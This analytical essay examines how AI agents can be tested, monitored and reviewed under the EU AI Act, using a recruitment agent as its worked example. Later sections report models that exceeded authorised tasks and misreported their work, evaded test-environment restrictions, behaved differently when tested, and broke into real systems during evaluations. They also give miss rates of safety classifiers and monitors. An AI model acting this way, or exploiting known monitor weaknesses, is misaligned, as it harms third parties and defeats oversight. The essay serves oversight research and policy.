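Such a plan removes the need for a new conformity assessment, but not for the test runs. It works best when the company knows what will change. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. An entry such as "the agent may use new tools" would be too vague, because a browser and a calendar create different risks. The company could plan for one named tool with fixed permissions, but it couldn't describe in advance every memory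 the agent might save or every way it might use the browser.

A plan can also miss effects outside the system it covers. In CERRE's hospital example, the vendor had declared in advance that it would update its risk scores, but the update still disrupted other vendors' systems. The FDA reviews each plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas the provider of a recruitment agent normally carries out its own conformity assessment. The provider would therefore be approving its own plan, and an authority might not examine it until something had gone wrong.

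### Sixteen changes a year

Suppose the recruitment company sells one configuration, and each year it updates the model four times and makes 12 smaller changes, such as editing the instructions or adjusting a tool. Repeating all 2,995 runs after each of the 16 changes adds 47,920 runs a year. If the company repeats the full test only after model updates and does 300 runs after each smaller change, it adds 15,580.

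| | Full test every time | Shorter test for smaller changes |
|---|---|---|
| Runs after model updates | 11,980 | 11,980 |
| Runs after smaller changes | 35,940 | 3,600 |
| Total added runs | 47,920 | 15,580 |
| Model use at $0.44 a run | $21,100 | $6,900 |
| Checking at five minutes a run | 3,990 hours | 1,300 hours |

The reduced plan counts as 5.2 re-tests a year in the testing formula, compared with 16 for the full plan. If the company made a separate claim for each of the seven configurations in the covering array, the added runs would rise to 335,440 under the full plan and 109,060 under the reduced one.

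Review time may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of model use. At 16 changes a year, the company makes one about every 23 days, but one person needs more than six working weeks to check 2,995 runs. Under the full plan, a single reviewer would still be checking one version when the company wanted to release the next.

The plan with less testing assumes that most of the earlier evidence remains valid after a smaller change. On their own, 300 runs without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100. If a change to the instructions raised the failure rate to 1 in 200, the 300-run test would have a 22% chance of missing it.

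The company can make better use of the 300 runs by concentrating them on the applications a change is meant to affect, such as those with foreign driving licences if a new instruction is only about such licences. But the language model receives the new instruction with every application, so the instruction may also affect how the model treats other documents.

The plan also depends on sorting changes correctly. A new model is a large change, but changing a single sentence in the instructions could affect more decisions than a minor model update. The sorting must also consider changes in combination, because some pairs of individually safe updates were unsafe together in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

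Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose the agent almost never fails at first, and each of the 12 smaller changes adds 0.01 percentage points to its failure rate. By the end of the year, the agent fails in about 1 in 830 applications, more often than the company claims. The last 300-run test would have only a 30% chance of showing a failure, while a full test would have a 97% chance. The full tests after model updates therefore also check the smaller changes made before them.

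If a company allows no failures, testing more often makes it more likely to hold back good versions. An agent that fails once in 58,000 applications has a 95% chance of passing one full test but only about a 44% chance of passing all 16. Under the cheaper plan, it has about a 77% chance of getting through the year's tests without a failure. Allowing a few failures therefore matters more for a company that re-tests often.

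Bundling changes could reduce the work further. If the company releases three smaller changes with each model update, it needs only four full tests, or 11,980 runs. That is fewer than under the lighter testing plan, and every release still gets a full test. However, corrections would take longer to reach employers, and a failure could come from any of the four changes in a release. An urgent security fix can't wait three months, so the company would still need a way to test some changes separately.

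### Detecting drift

These calculations include only changes that the company knows about. To detect other changes, Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's state at set intervals, including its available tools, its memory and the rules that apply to it. The provider then compares the agent's behaviour with a baseline from the conformity assessment. If the difference exceeds a set threshold, the provider reassesses the agent and follows a written procedure to decide whether a substantial modification has occurred.

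A suitable threshold depends on how much the behaviour normally varies. Suppose the recruitment agent invited 30% of applicants to an interview during its assessment. With 2,000 applications a day, chance alone typically moves the daily share by about one percentage point. If the company sets the threshold at three times that amount, chance will trigger about one alert a year. With 20 independent measures and the same rule, it will trigger about 20 a year.

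Small groups are much harder to monitor. If 2% of applicants belong to a particular group, the agent handles only 40 of their applications a day, and it would take a shift of about 22 percentage points in one day to trigger the same rule. To lower the threshold to five points, the company would have to combine about 19 days of applications. By then, the agent might have unfairly rejected dozens of people.

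A change in the invitation rate may also come from the applicants. If a nearby warehouse closes and its experienced staff apply, the agent should invite more people. To tell whether the agent or the applicants changed, the company can run the same test applications through the agent's saved states from March and September. If the September version invites fewer people, something in the agent has changed. The company can then put the March memory into the September version to see whether the memory is responsible. It needs to run each version several times to allow for random variation.

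This comparison doesn't work if the model's developer has withdrawn the March model. The company can save its own instructions and memory, but it usually can't save a model that runs on another company's computers. It can keep the old test results, but it can no longer try the old agent on new applications.

Data protection law can also limit what the company keeps. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority wants strict retention periods for agents' memories and a way for people to have their data erased. A saved copy of the memory may contain applicants' personal details, and if the company deletes those details, it can no longer restore the agent's memory exactly as it was in March. Keeping personal details out of long-term memory would avoid most of this conflict.

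There is little good evidence on how quickly agents drift in practice. Nannini and colleagues cite a study by Rath that proposes an Agent Stability Index and distinguishes drift in the meaning of an agent's output, in coordination between agents, and in their behaviour. Rath finds that performance does not decline at a steady rate, which would make the decline hard to predict from a few early measurements. But the results come from simulations and theoretical modelling, so they can't show how much a recruitment agent would change over six months of real use.

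In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou measured changes in a real service by comparing the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, a model that is now long outdated. In their first analysis, its accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version nearly always guessed that it wasn't. The test therefore showed a large change in the model's behaviour, but almost nothing about whether it had become worse at recognising primes.

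## How much of an agent's activity must be monitored

A provider can repeat its tests often, but they cover only cases that somebody has chosen. Monitoring covers what the agent does to real applicants, but people can't review all of it. If one run takes five minutes to read, the recruitment agent's 2,000 runs a day would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working full-time. The employer could have those people screen the applications instead. The cost of monitoring therefore depends mostly on how the provider and the employer choose the small share of activity that people read.

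### From record to intervention

Suppose the agent misreads the expiry date on a forklift licence and prepares a rejection letter for a qualified applicant. The software around the model records the agent's call to the email tool. An automatic screen, which can be a simple rule or another language model, then compares the letter with the rest of the run. It raises an alert because the date in the letter differs from the date on the CV. A recruiter reads the run, confirms that something is wrong, stops the letter and has the application assessed again.

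The recruiter can stop the rejection letter only if the screen runs before the letter goes out. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes automatic monitoring that follows an agent as it works, flags unusual behaviour, and either halts the agent or alerts a person. The employer could give recruiters several hours to check alerts by holding every rejection until the next morning, which would inconvenience applicants little. It couldn't delay interview bookings in the same way, because somebody else might take the slot.

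### What to record

AAIF, a foundation that promotes open standards for AI agents, recommends recording both what an agent requested and what happened. If the recruitment agent tries to book an interview for Tuesday at ten and gets an error, someone reading a log of requests alone could think the interview had been scheduled. AAIF also recommends recording which versions of the model and company policy were in use, and protecting the log from later changes. Without these measures, an employer facing a complaint in October couldn't show which instructions the agent had followed in June, or that nobody had edited the log since.

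Article 26 of the EU AI Act generally requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. For the recruitment agent, six months of logs would contain about 9.1 million entries. Assuming 200 kilobytes per entry, which leaves room for the text the model was working from, the log would take up about 1.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that it would be impractical for a bank to keep and process logs of every model call, reasoning step and tool call. A bank may have hundreds of agents, and making their logs searchable and secure probably costs more than storing them. For a single agent of this size, though, storage is no reason to record less.

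A harder problem is that no single company has the whole record. When the recruitment agent sends a letter, the model's developer may have the model's input and output text, the recruitment company has the tool call, and the employer's mail server has the proof of delivery. If the letter went to the wrong person, an investigator may need all three to find out whether the model chose the wrong address, the recruitment company's software changed it, or the employer's records were out of date. The entries also need a common run number, because matching them by time is unreliable when several runs overlap.

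Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem across the field in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. They found that logs are often scattered across separate systems, and that developers, hosts and providers each have only part of the information. Companies can't always pool it, because their logs may contain personal data they can't legally share without consent, or data they have promised business customers to keep private.

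Srikumar and Nguyen propose a shared format for agents' records that would list which model, tools and data an agent used. The same monitoring software could then work across companies, and records from different companies would be easier to combine, but the companies would still have to agree to hand them over.

Detailed logs also put the privacy of the people they describe at risk. The recruitment agent's chat channel collects answers that may mention health or family, and a complete log copies those answers where more people may read them. Srikumar and Nguyen want the designers of a shared log format to decide from the start what companies log, who can see it and how long they keep it.

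The recruitment company could, for example, log a reference to each CV instead of a copy. Once the employer deleted the CV, nobody could use the log to see its contents, but a reviewer also couldn't check whether the agent had read it correctly. Leaving out names doesn't fully protect people. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that the times and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its user.

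### Why nearly all alerts are false

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that a monitor wrongly flags. Even a low rate produces many alerts when almost every action is harmless:

*Alerts = harmful actions × share caught + harmless actions × false alarm rate*

If 5 of the recruitment agent's 50,000 daily actions are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise an average of 4.5 real alerts and about 500 false ones a day, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts will be real.

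A recruiter has to read the surrounding run to judge an alert. At five minutes each, the alerts take 42 hours a day, a quarter of the time needed to read every run, even though the monitor flags only about 1% of actions. The saving is this small because each run has 25 actions, any of which can set off a false alarm. If false alarms occur independently, about 22% of runs contain at least one.

Making the agent safer barely reduces the work of reviewing alerts, because the number of alerts depends almost entirely on how much the agent does. If the agent took one harmful action a day instead of five, the monitor would still raise about 501 alerts, and only about 1 in 560 would point to a harmful action. An employer that receives twice as many applications needs about twice as many hours of review, whether or not the agent makes more mistakes.

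### Screening in two stages

With only 504 alerts to examine, a second screen can be more thorough than the monitor, which examined 50,000 actions. If the second screen removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, 25 false alarms and about 4 real ones remain, and reviewing these 29 alerts takes 2.4 hours. But the employer would then miss about 19% of harmful actions instead of 10%, or about 28 instead of 15 over 30 days.

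Anthropic has measured a similar trade-off in its coding agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that decides which actions to allow or block before they take effect. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.

On 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic's employees, the second look cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what its user wanted, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The second look therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the correct ones, close to the assumptions in the recruitment example.

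Because the test included only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The false alarm rate is better established, and the recruitment example is optimistic by comparison. At Anthropic's rates, the recruitment agent's two screens would still leave about 204 alerts a day, which would take 17 hours to review instead of 2.4, because Anthropic's quick check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and the example assumed 1%.

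Anthropic avoids most of this review by not sending every alert to a person. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops and brings in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually means one extra attempt. This works well for programming, where there is often another way to complete a task, but less well for rejection letters. A recruitment agent that couldn't reject an applicant might send an invitation instead, which would get past the block but could be just as wrong.

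Claude Code also runs the check when an agent hands work to a sub-agent and when the results come back. The sub-agent treats the orchestrator's instruction as the user's request, so a task that no user requested can look authorised. Similarly, a monitor that covers only the recruitment agent's letter-writing sub-agent can check that a letter matches the recorded outcome, but not whether the outcome was right.

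*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the first independent evaluation of Anthropic's classifier, found a much higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous requests. Across 253 actions, the system missed 81% of those it should have blocked and wrongly flagged 19.8% of the rest, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Such a hard test is a poor guide to the miss rate in ordinary use. But many of the misses came from file edits, and Anthropic lets edits inside a user's project skip the classifier because the user can review and reverse them later.

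### What automatic screening costs

Screening also takes computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows how much computing power can be saved by screening in stages. Its classifiers look for harmful content in conversations, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper therefore provides evidence about how much computing power screening needs, but not about how well a monitor would recognise a harmful action by an agent.

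An earlier version of the classifiers added about 23% to the computing needed to run the main model. Anthropic found a similar figure, about 25%, when it used one of its smaller models to screen a larger one. In a later version, a small classifier screened every exchange and a larger one examined the roughly 10% that the small one flagged. The small classifier cost about a third as much per exchange. If the large one costs 1 unit, the average cost of screening an exchange is:

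*1/3 + 10% × 1 ≈ 0.43 units*

This is less than half the computation needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the remaining computation because it examines every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, which adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the finished system adds roughly 1% computational overhead and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests.

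The recruitment company can copy the two stages but probably not the probe, which requires access to the model's internal calculations. Companies that use a model through another company's service normally don't have that access.

Even without the probe, computing would be a small part of the cost. At $0.44 a run, the recruitment agent's model use costs $880 a day, and a 23% overhead would add about $200. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as the agent itself, which would add $880 instead. At the assumed $40 an hour, cutting human review from 42 hours a day to 2.4 would reduce its cost from about $1,680 to about $97, so the employer would save money even with a fairly expensive second screen.

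### What a random sample can find

The employer could also ignore the alerts and read a random 1% of runs. That is 20 runs, or 500 actions, and takes 100 minutes a day. If the day's five harmful actions are in different runs, the sample has about a 5% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99⁵). Over 30 days, with 150 harmful actions, the chance rises to about 78%, but reviewers would typically have seen only one or two of them.

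The table compares the methods, assuming that reviewers recognise every harmful action they read.

| Method | What people read each day | Review time | Harmful actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 2,000 runs | 167 hours | 5 a day |
| Monitor alone | 504 alerts | 42 hours | 4.5 a day |
| Monitor and second screen | 29 alerts | 2.4 hours | About 4 a day |
| Random 1% of runs | 20 runs | 1.7 hours | About 1 every 20 days |

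Random samples can't be relied on to stop rare harmful actions, but they work well for finding common problems, including ones that nobody built a screen to detect. If 5% of runs produced a letter with a confusing explanation, a day's sample would have a 64% chance of including one, and five days' samples would almost certainly include one. The employer could also use the samples to estimate how common the problem is. Alerts can't provide that estimate because they cover only what the monitor flags, so random samples are more useful than alerts for tracking changes in an agent's overall behaviour.

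They are much less useful for measuring what the monitor misses. In the recruitment example, the monitor lets through one harmful action every two days, among almost 100,000 harmless ones. To have a 95% chance of finding one, people would have to read nearly 300,000 actions that raised no alert, which would take about 1,000 hours. Planting known failures, as a provider can do to check the graders of its tests, takes far less reading.

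### How well people review alerts

Reviewers miss some of the harmful actions they read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code and approved or refused its requests to act. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for these commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

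Anthropic sells the product it was testing. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. In normal use, people approve 97% of requests, but most of those are presumably harmless. The drop from 17% to 5% is more persuasive because the testers had little at stake throughout. It suggests fatigue, unless the testers who got through 50 requests were less careful from the start.

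Adding the testers' review to the classifier would have made almost no difference. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Reviewers who handle few requests and know the system well may do much better than the testers.

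People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of that difference may reflect taste, since users can reject a safe plan because they dislike it. Still, a recruiter may do better deciding on a whole application than approving 25 tool calls one at a time.

Cybersecurity teams have long had the same problem. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of security operations centre staff experience burnout. Reviewing an agent's decisions can also require specialist knowledge. For example, a recruiter alerted to a rejection has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory.

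Fatigue strengthens the case for a second screen. Suppose, for illustration, that a recruiter recognises half of the real cases among 504 alerts but 90% of those among 29. The recruiter would find about 2.3 harmful actions a day with the longer list and about 3.6 with the shorter one, even though the second screen has discarded some real alerts. The shorter list leads to more harmful actions being found whenever the recognition rate on the longer list is less than nine-tenths of the rate on the shorter one.

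### Monitoring by level of risk

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies should monitor an agent according to the harm it could do. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs much less monitoring than one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. They say companies currently decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

Partnership on AI suggests three criteria: how serious a failure would be, how reversible the action is, and how much freedom the agent has to choose tools and retain information. Its examples place scheduling among low-stakes tasks and sending messages among irreversible actions. By these criteria, the recruitment company would screen rejection letters before they go out and check interview bookings afterwards, but could leave most calendar look-ups unmonitored.

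Suppose only 5 of the 25 actions in each run change anything outside the agent. Screening only those would mean checking 10,000 actions a day and would produce about 104 alerts, of which 9 would remain after the second screen. Reviewing those 9 would take 45 minutes. The calculation is valid only if every harmful action is among the five.

Even if the monitor screens only the letter, it needs access to the whole run, because the mistake may be in an earlier step. The company also has to decide correctly which actions the monitor can safely skip. The file edits in *Measuring the Permission Gate* show how much a monitor can miss when that decision is wrong.

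Srikumar and Nguyen also recommend sampling, as network engineers do when they log 1 in 1,000 data packets. Sampling reveals patterns in heavy traffic, but a 1-in-1,000 sample of the recruitment agent's actions would include a harmful one on only about 1 day in 200. If the company logged only this sample, it also couldn't reconstruct what happened to most applicants who complained. Article 12 requires logging that makes a high-risk system traceable, so the company probably has to record nearly everything. It can save effort by screening and reading less of the record.

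### Constraints instead of monitoring

Srikumar and Nguyen see monitoring as a way to deal with failures that nobody has predicted. They discuss the objection that companies should instead confine agents to closed environments and limit their capabilities so that they can't do much harm. They agree that such limits matter, but reply that these work only against failures somebody has predicted.

Their reply overestimates monitors, because a screen built to recognise known failures can also miss new ones. A stronger argument is that some harmful actions use permissions the agent needs for its job. The recruitment agent must be able to send rejections, and no permission setting can distinguish a deserved rejection from a mistaken one.

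Constraints can still reduce monitoring considerably. If the email tool accepts only the address on the applicant's own file, recruiters don't have to look for letters addressed to strangers. The surrounding software can also raise an alert whenever it blocks a forbidden call. An agent that works properly should rarely trigger these alerts, so a recruiter would have good reason to read each one.

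### Gaps in current practice

Companies have little established monitoring practice to follow. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found something unusual. They also described high costs and difficulty hiring qualified people. Rao and colleagues cite one warning that human reviewers may not keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems, and another that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring.

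The report's open questions include whether monitoring should depend on risk, how often to monitor, and how to divide the work between people and software. The workshops and the literature covered compliance less than most other topics. Because the report collects opinions and papers, it can't show how common each problem is. Its material dates from June 2025 or earlier, and some tools have since improved.

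Every calculation about alerts depends on ground truth, meaning reliable information about which of a system's outputs were correct. Rao and colleagues report that this information is often late, expensive or unavailable. The figure of five harmful actions a day for the recruitment agent is an assumption, and a real employer would struggle to measure the real number. A manager will probably notice at the interview if the agent has invited an unsuitable applicant, but will never meet the suitable applicants it rejects. The employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the agent wanted to reject, which would take managers' time but give some direct evidence of how often the agent wrongly rejects people.

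## What periodic review can and cannot establish

Periodic review is an assessment at a fixed point, such as a release or the end of a year. The reviewer picks the cases, decides beforehand what counts as a failure, and has time to read the results. Another large advantage is that the right answer can be known in advance. A recruiter who reads a rejection often can't tell whether the applicant deserved it, but a provider running a test can, because it wrote the application. The findings cover only what the reviewer examined.

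Here is an invented example of what a careful report on the recruitment agent might contain. In March 2028, version 4 of the agent handled 2,995 test applications for warehouse jobs, and the graders found no serious mistakes. The agent had 12 tools, and its memory was cleared after each application. The provider can claim, at the usual 95% confidence level, that this version makes serious mistakes in fewer than 1 in 1,000 applications of the same kind. The claim doesn't cover version 5, applications for nursing jobs, or mistakes the graders couldn't recognise.

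Evidence from a periodic review stops being valid when the version changes or the conditions of use differ from those of the test, and the review comes too late if the harm happens first. The recruitment company makes a change about every 23 days, so an annual review would describe the running version for roughly three weeks of the year. The conditions can differ even if the company changes nothing, for example if an employer starts using the agent at a port where half of the drivers hold foreign licences. A review before release cannot undo damage that a model does while its developer is still training or testing it.

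### The case for a decision before release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests had shown that the model went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. It had improved in other respects. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

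A monitor on ChatGPT might have detected the same behaviour, but only after the model had acted, and one user at a time. A review also makes it easier to compare a new model with its predecessor, because the tester can give both the same tasks. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but does not name the evaluations.

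That omission limits what outsiders can learn from the case. OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and made the decision, so nobody else can tell how far the model fell short or whether another developer would have released it. The decision also followed a summer of embarrassing incidents, which may have made OpenAI stricter than usual. Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Such cases may be rare because most models pass fair tests, or because developers seldom stop a launch over a test result.

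Stopping a release matters more for agents than for chatbots because agents' actions can be hard to reverse. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain why two common ways to limit damage suit agents poorly. An emergency stop works only if somebody has specified in advance which events should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to. The recruitment company can restore its database to Monday's version, but that won't bring back an applicant who was rejected on Tuesday and took another job on Wednesday.

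A review also ends in a single decision that someone is accountable for. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must register a high-risk system before it enters the market and, as part of the registration, declare that the system conforms. Monitoring divides responsibility among more people. In hiring, for example, a recruiter judges the day's alerts and an engineer adjusts the filters, but it may be nobody's job to ask whether the employer should be using the agent at all.

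Responsibility is even harder to establish after something has gone wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model, a tool and the deployment settings may together cause an agent's harm, whereas the duty to report a serious incident depends on a causal link to the AI system. A reviewer who tests the agent before release only has to show that it failed the test, without tracing the cause.

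The value of the decision depends on the standard behind it. Most providers assess their own systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the technical standards offer ways to measure accuracy but don't set a minimum level. Providers therefore largely set their own thresholds, as OpenAI did.

The provider also decides whether its system needs a conformity assessment. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% under the Act's risk categories. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers settled the final text, so the share may be lower now. But a wrong classification does more damage than a weak test, because the review may never take place.

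### Failures that the tests missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When a limited group inside OpenAI began to use it, they saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, because test conditions differed from actual use.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions asked participants to post on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions of its test environment, then posted there. Earlier models had given up when the restrictions blocked them. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other participants had already seen the result and used it in their own entries. The leak did little harm because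 it only revealed a good idea for a contest, but confidential data could have leaked the same way.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new evaluations based on the failures, trained the model to keep to its instructions over long runs, and added monitoring that covers a whole run instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access. By 20 July the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

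A review before public release would have missed this behaviour if it had relied on OpenAI's existing evaluations, though a review with longer tests might have caught it. More short runs can't replace longer ones, because even a million clean runs that each stop after 30 minutes would not show what the model does after an hour.

The pause also produced new evaluations that should help in reviewing the next model. OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI was assessing its own product, however, and has an interest in presenting limited early use as the answer. Its admission that its tests had failed is easier to believe, since it had little to gain from making it. OpenAI still calls evaluation before deployment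 essential.

The gap between test and use extends beyond OpenAI. Rao and colleagues observe that most evaluations before deployment take place in controlled environments, and give this as one reason to monitor systems afterwards. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the evidence by a large international group of experts, warns that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which has made reliable testing before deployment harder. Running more tests doesn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, thousands of clean runs mainly show that it can recognise tests.

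### Harm before any release

Models can also make the opposite mistake and take the real world for a test. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cybersecurity tests for similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the outside company that supplied the test environments had left the connection open.

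In the most serious of the three incidents, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's data. In another, software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems. One of the three models stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, but another carried on after recognising that its target was real.

The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, and four of those six runs affected the same organisation. About 1 in 23,500 runs was therefore involved in an incident, which is twice the rate obtained by dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs.

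A review before public release could not have prevented this harm, because tests like these are part of such a review. Anthropic had left out the safeguards it adds for customers to measure what the models could do without them. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, the released models would have posed less risk to the public than the tests posed to the three organisations. Anthropic names simpler precautions that might have helped, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the records during them.

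The earliest incidents happened in April, so evidence of them had been in Anthropic's records for about three months when it began its search on 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

A similar delay followed an incident in Australia. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, an internal OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June 2026. The agent was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved public and non-public data.

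OpenAI looked back over what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, about 54 days after the access. It first told somebody in Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff there saw the message the next day. The agency's own systems had also missed the access. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

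The damage appears to have been small. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, and BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister as saying the portal held only aggregated statistics.

BOL News describes the event as part of a training exercise, while OpenAI calls it an evaluation. Either way, a review before public release would have come too late to protect the portal. The review might still have kept a model with this tendency from reaching the public if the reviewers had checked the training records. Jain has said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users, but the Medicare agent was working inside the company and had not yet had to meet it.

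Another OpenAI incident suggests how much sooner continuous monitoring can reveal a problem. On 20 September, according to Mint, a research model in training reached a public chatbot although it was supposed to work offline. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The monitoring didn't prevent the access either. OpenAI had also tightened its controls over the summer, so comparing the two incidents doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring. Still, the difference between 15 minutes and 54 days suggests that most of the delay in June was avoidable.

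### How often the rules require a review

Laws differ in what triggers a review. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system enters the market and another after any substantial modification, with no fixed interval. A recruitment agent could go years without a new assessment if its provider had planned for every change, or it could need several in a single year. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors, so it covers who carries out an audit and leaves frequency to other rules.

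An annual audit might find slow drift that nobody had reported as a change, but it could miss a bad update for months. The EU's trigger applies as soon as a change is known, but it doesn't catch changes that nobody notices.

The cost of waiting can be estimated for the recruitment agent, whether or not each law would cover it. Suppose a fault begins on a random day of the year and causes the agent to make 20 serious mistakes a day, or 1 in 100 applications. On average, half an interval passes before the next review. A full test of 2,995 runs would almost certainly reveal a fault this common, so:

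*Mistakes before discovery = mistakes per day × days between reviews / 2*

| Time between full reviews | Average wait | Mistakes before discovery | Checking per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 183 days | 3,650 | 250 hours |
| Three months | 46 days | 910 | 1,000 hours |
| A month | 15 days | 300 | 3,000 hours |
| A week | 3.5 days | 70 | 13,000 hours |

Halving the time between reviews halves the harm but doubles the work. Weekly reviews would keep about eight people busy all year, and the agent would still make 70 serious mistakes before anybody found the fault.

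By comparison, reading the two-stage monitor's 29 alerts a day would take about 880 hours a year, slightly less than four full reviews. If the monitor could detect this kind of mistake, it would probably reveal the fault on the first day, but otherwise the fault could go on for years. A review with different graders and prepared cases would then have a better chance of finding it, so even a company with good monitoring has a reason to keep doing occasional full reviews.

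### What regulators see after release

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's rules give regulators little information about agents in use, because most reporting takes place before a system enters the market. What is reported may be correct at the time but show little about what the agent later does with new tools or in new surroundings. Providers must keep their risk assessments and documentation up to date, but Gardhouse and colleagues think periodic reports can generally satisfy that duty, and these may also miss important information.

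Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life, which seems to answer this argument. But the provider keeps the data and has no routine duty under the article to send them to an authority. If the recruitment agent's invitation rate fell by a third for one group of applicants, the provider should notice, but the regulator might never find out.

Regulators can, however, ask for more information. Gardhouse and colleagues list wide powers to demand documentation and datasets, to inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, to see source code. Article 72 makes these powers more useful, because a provider can't reply that it never collected any data. The criticism is therefore right about what regulators routinely receive, but too strong if it means that they cannot find out more.

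Regulators need a reason to use their powers to examine one agent among thousands, such as an incident report, a complaint, a whistleblower or an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Slow drift may produce none of these, since a rejected applicant sees only one decision and has nothing to compare it with. Even after a serious incident, the provider must investigate but has no specific duty to report what it found.

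Article 72 would not have covered the incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI either, because it applies to high-risk systems after they enter the market, and these models were still in testing or internal use. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties to report serious incidents, but there too someone has to establish that the model caused the harm.

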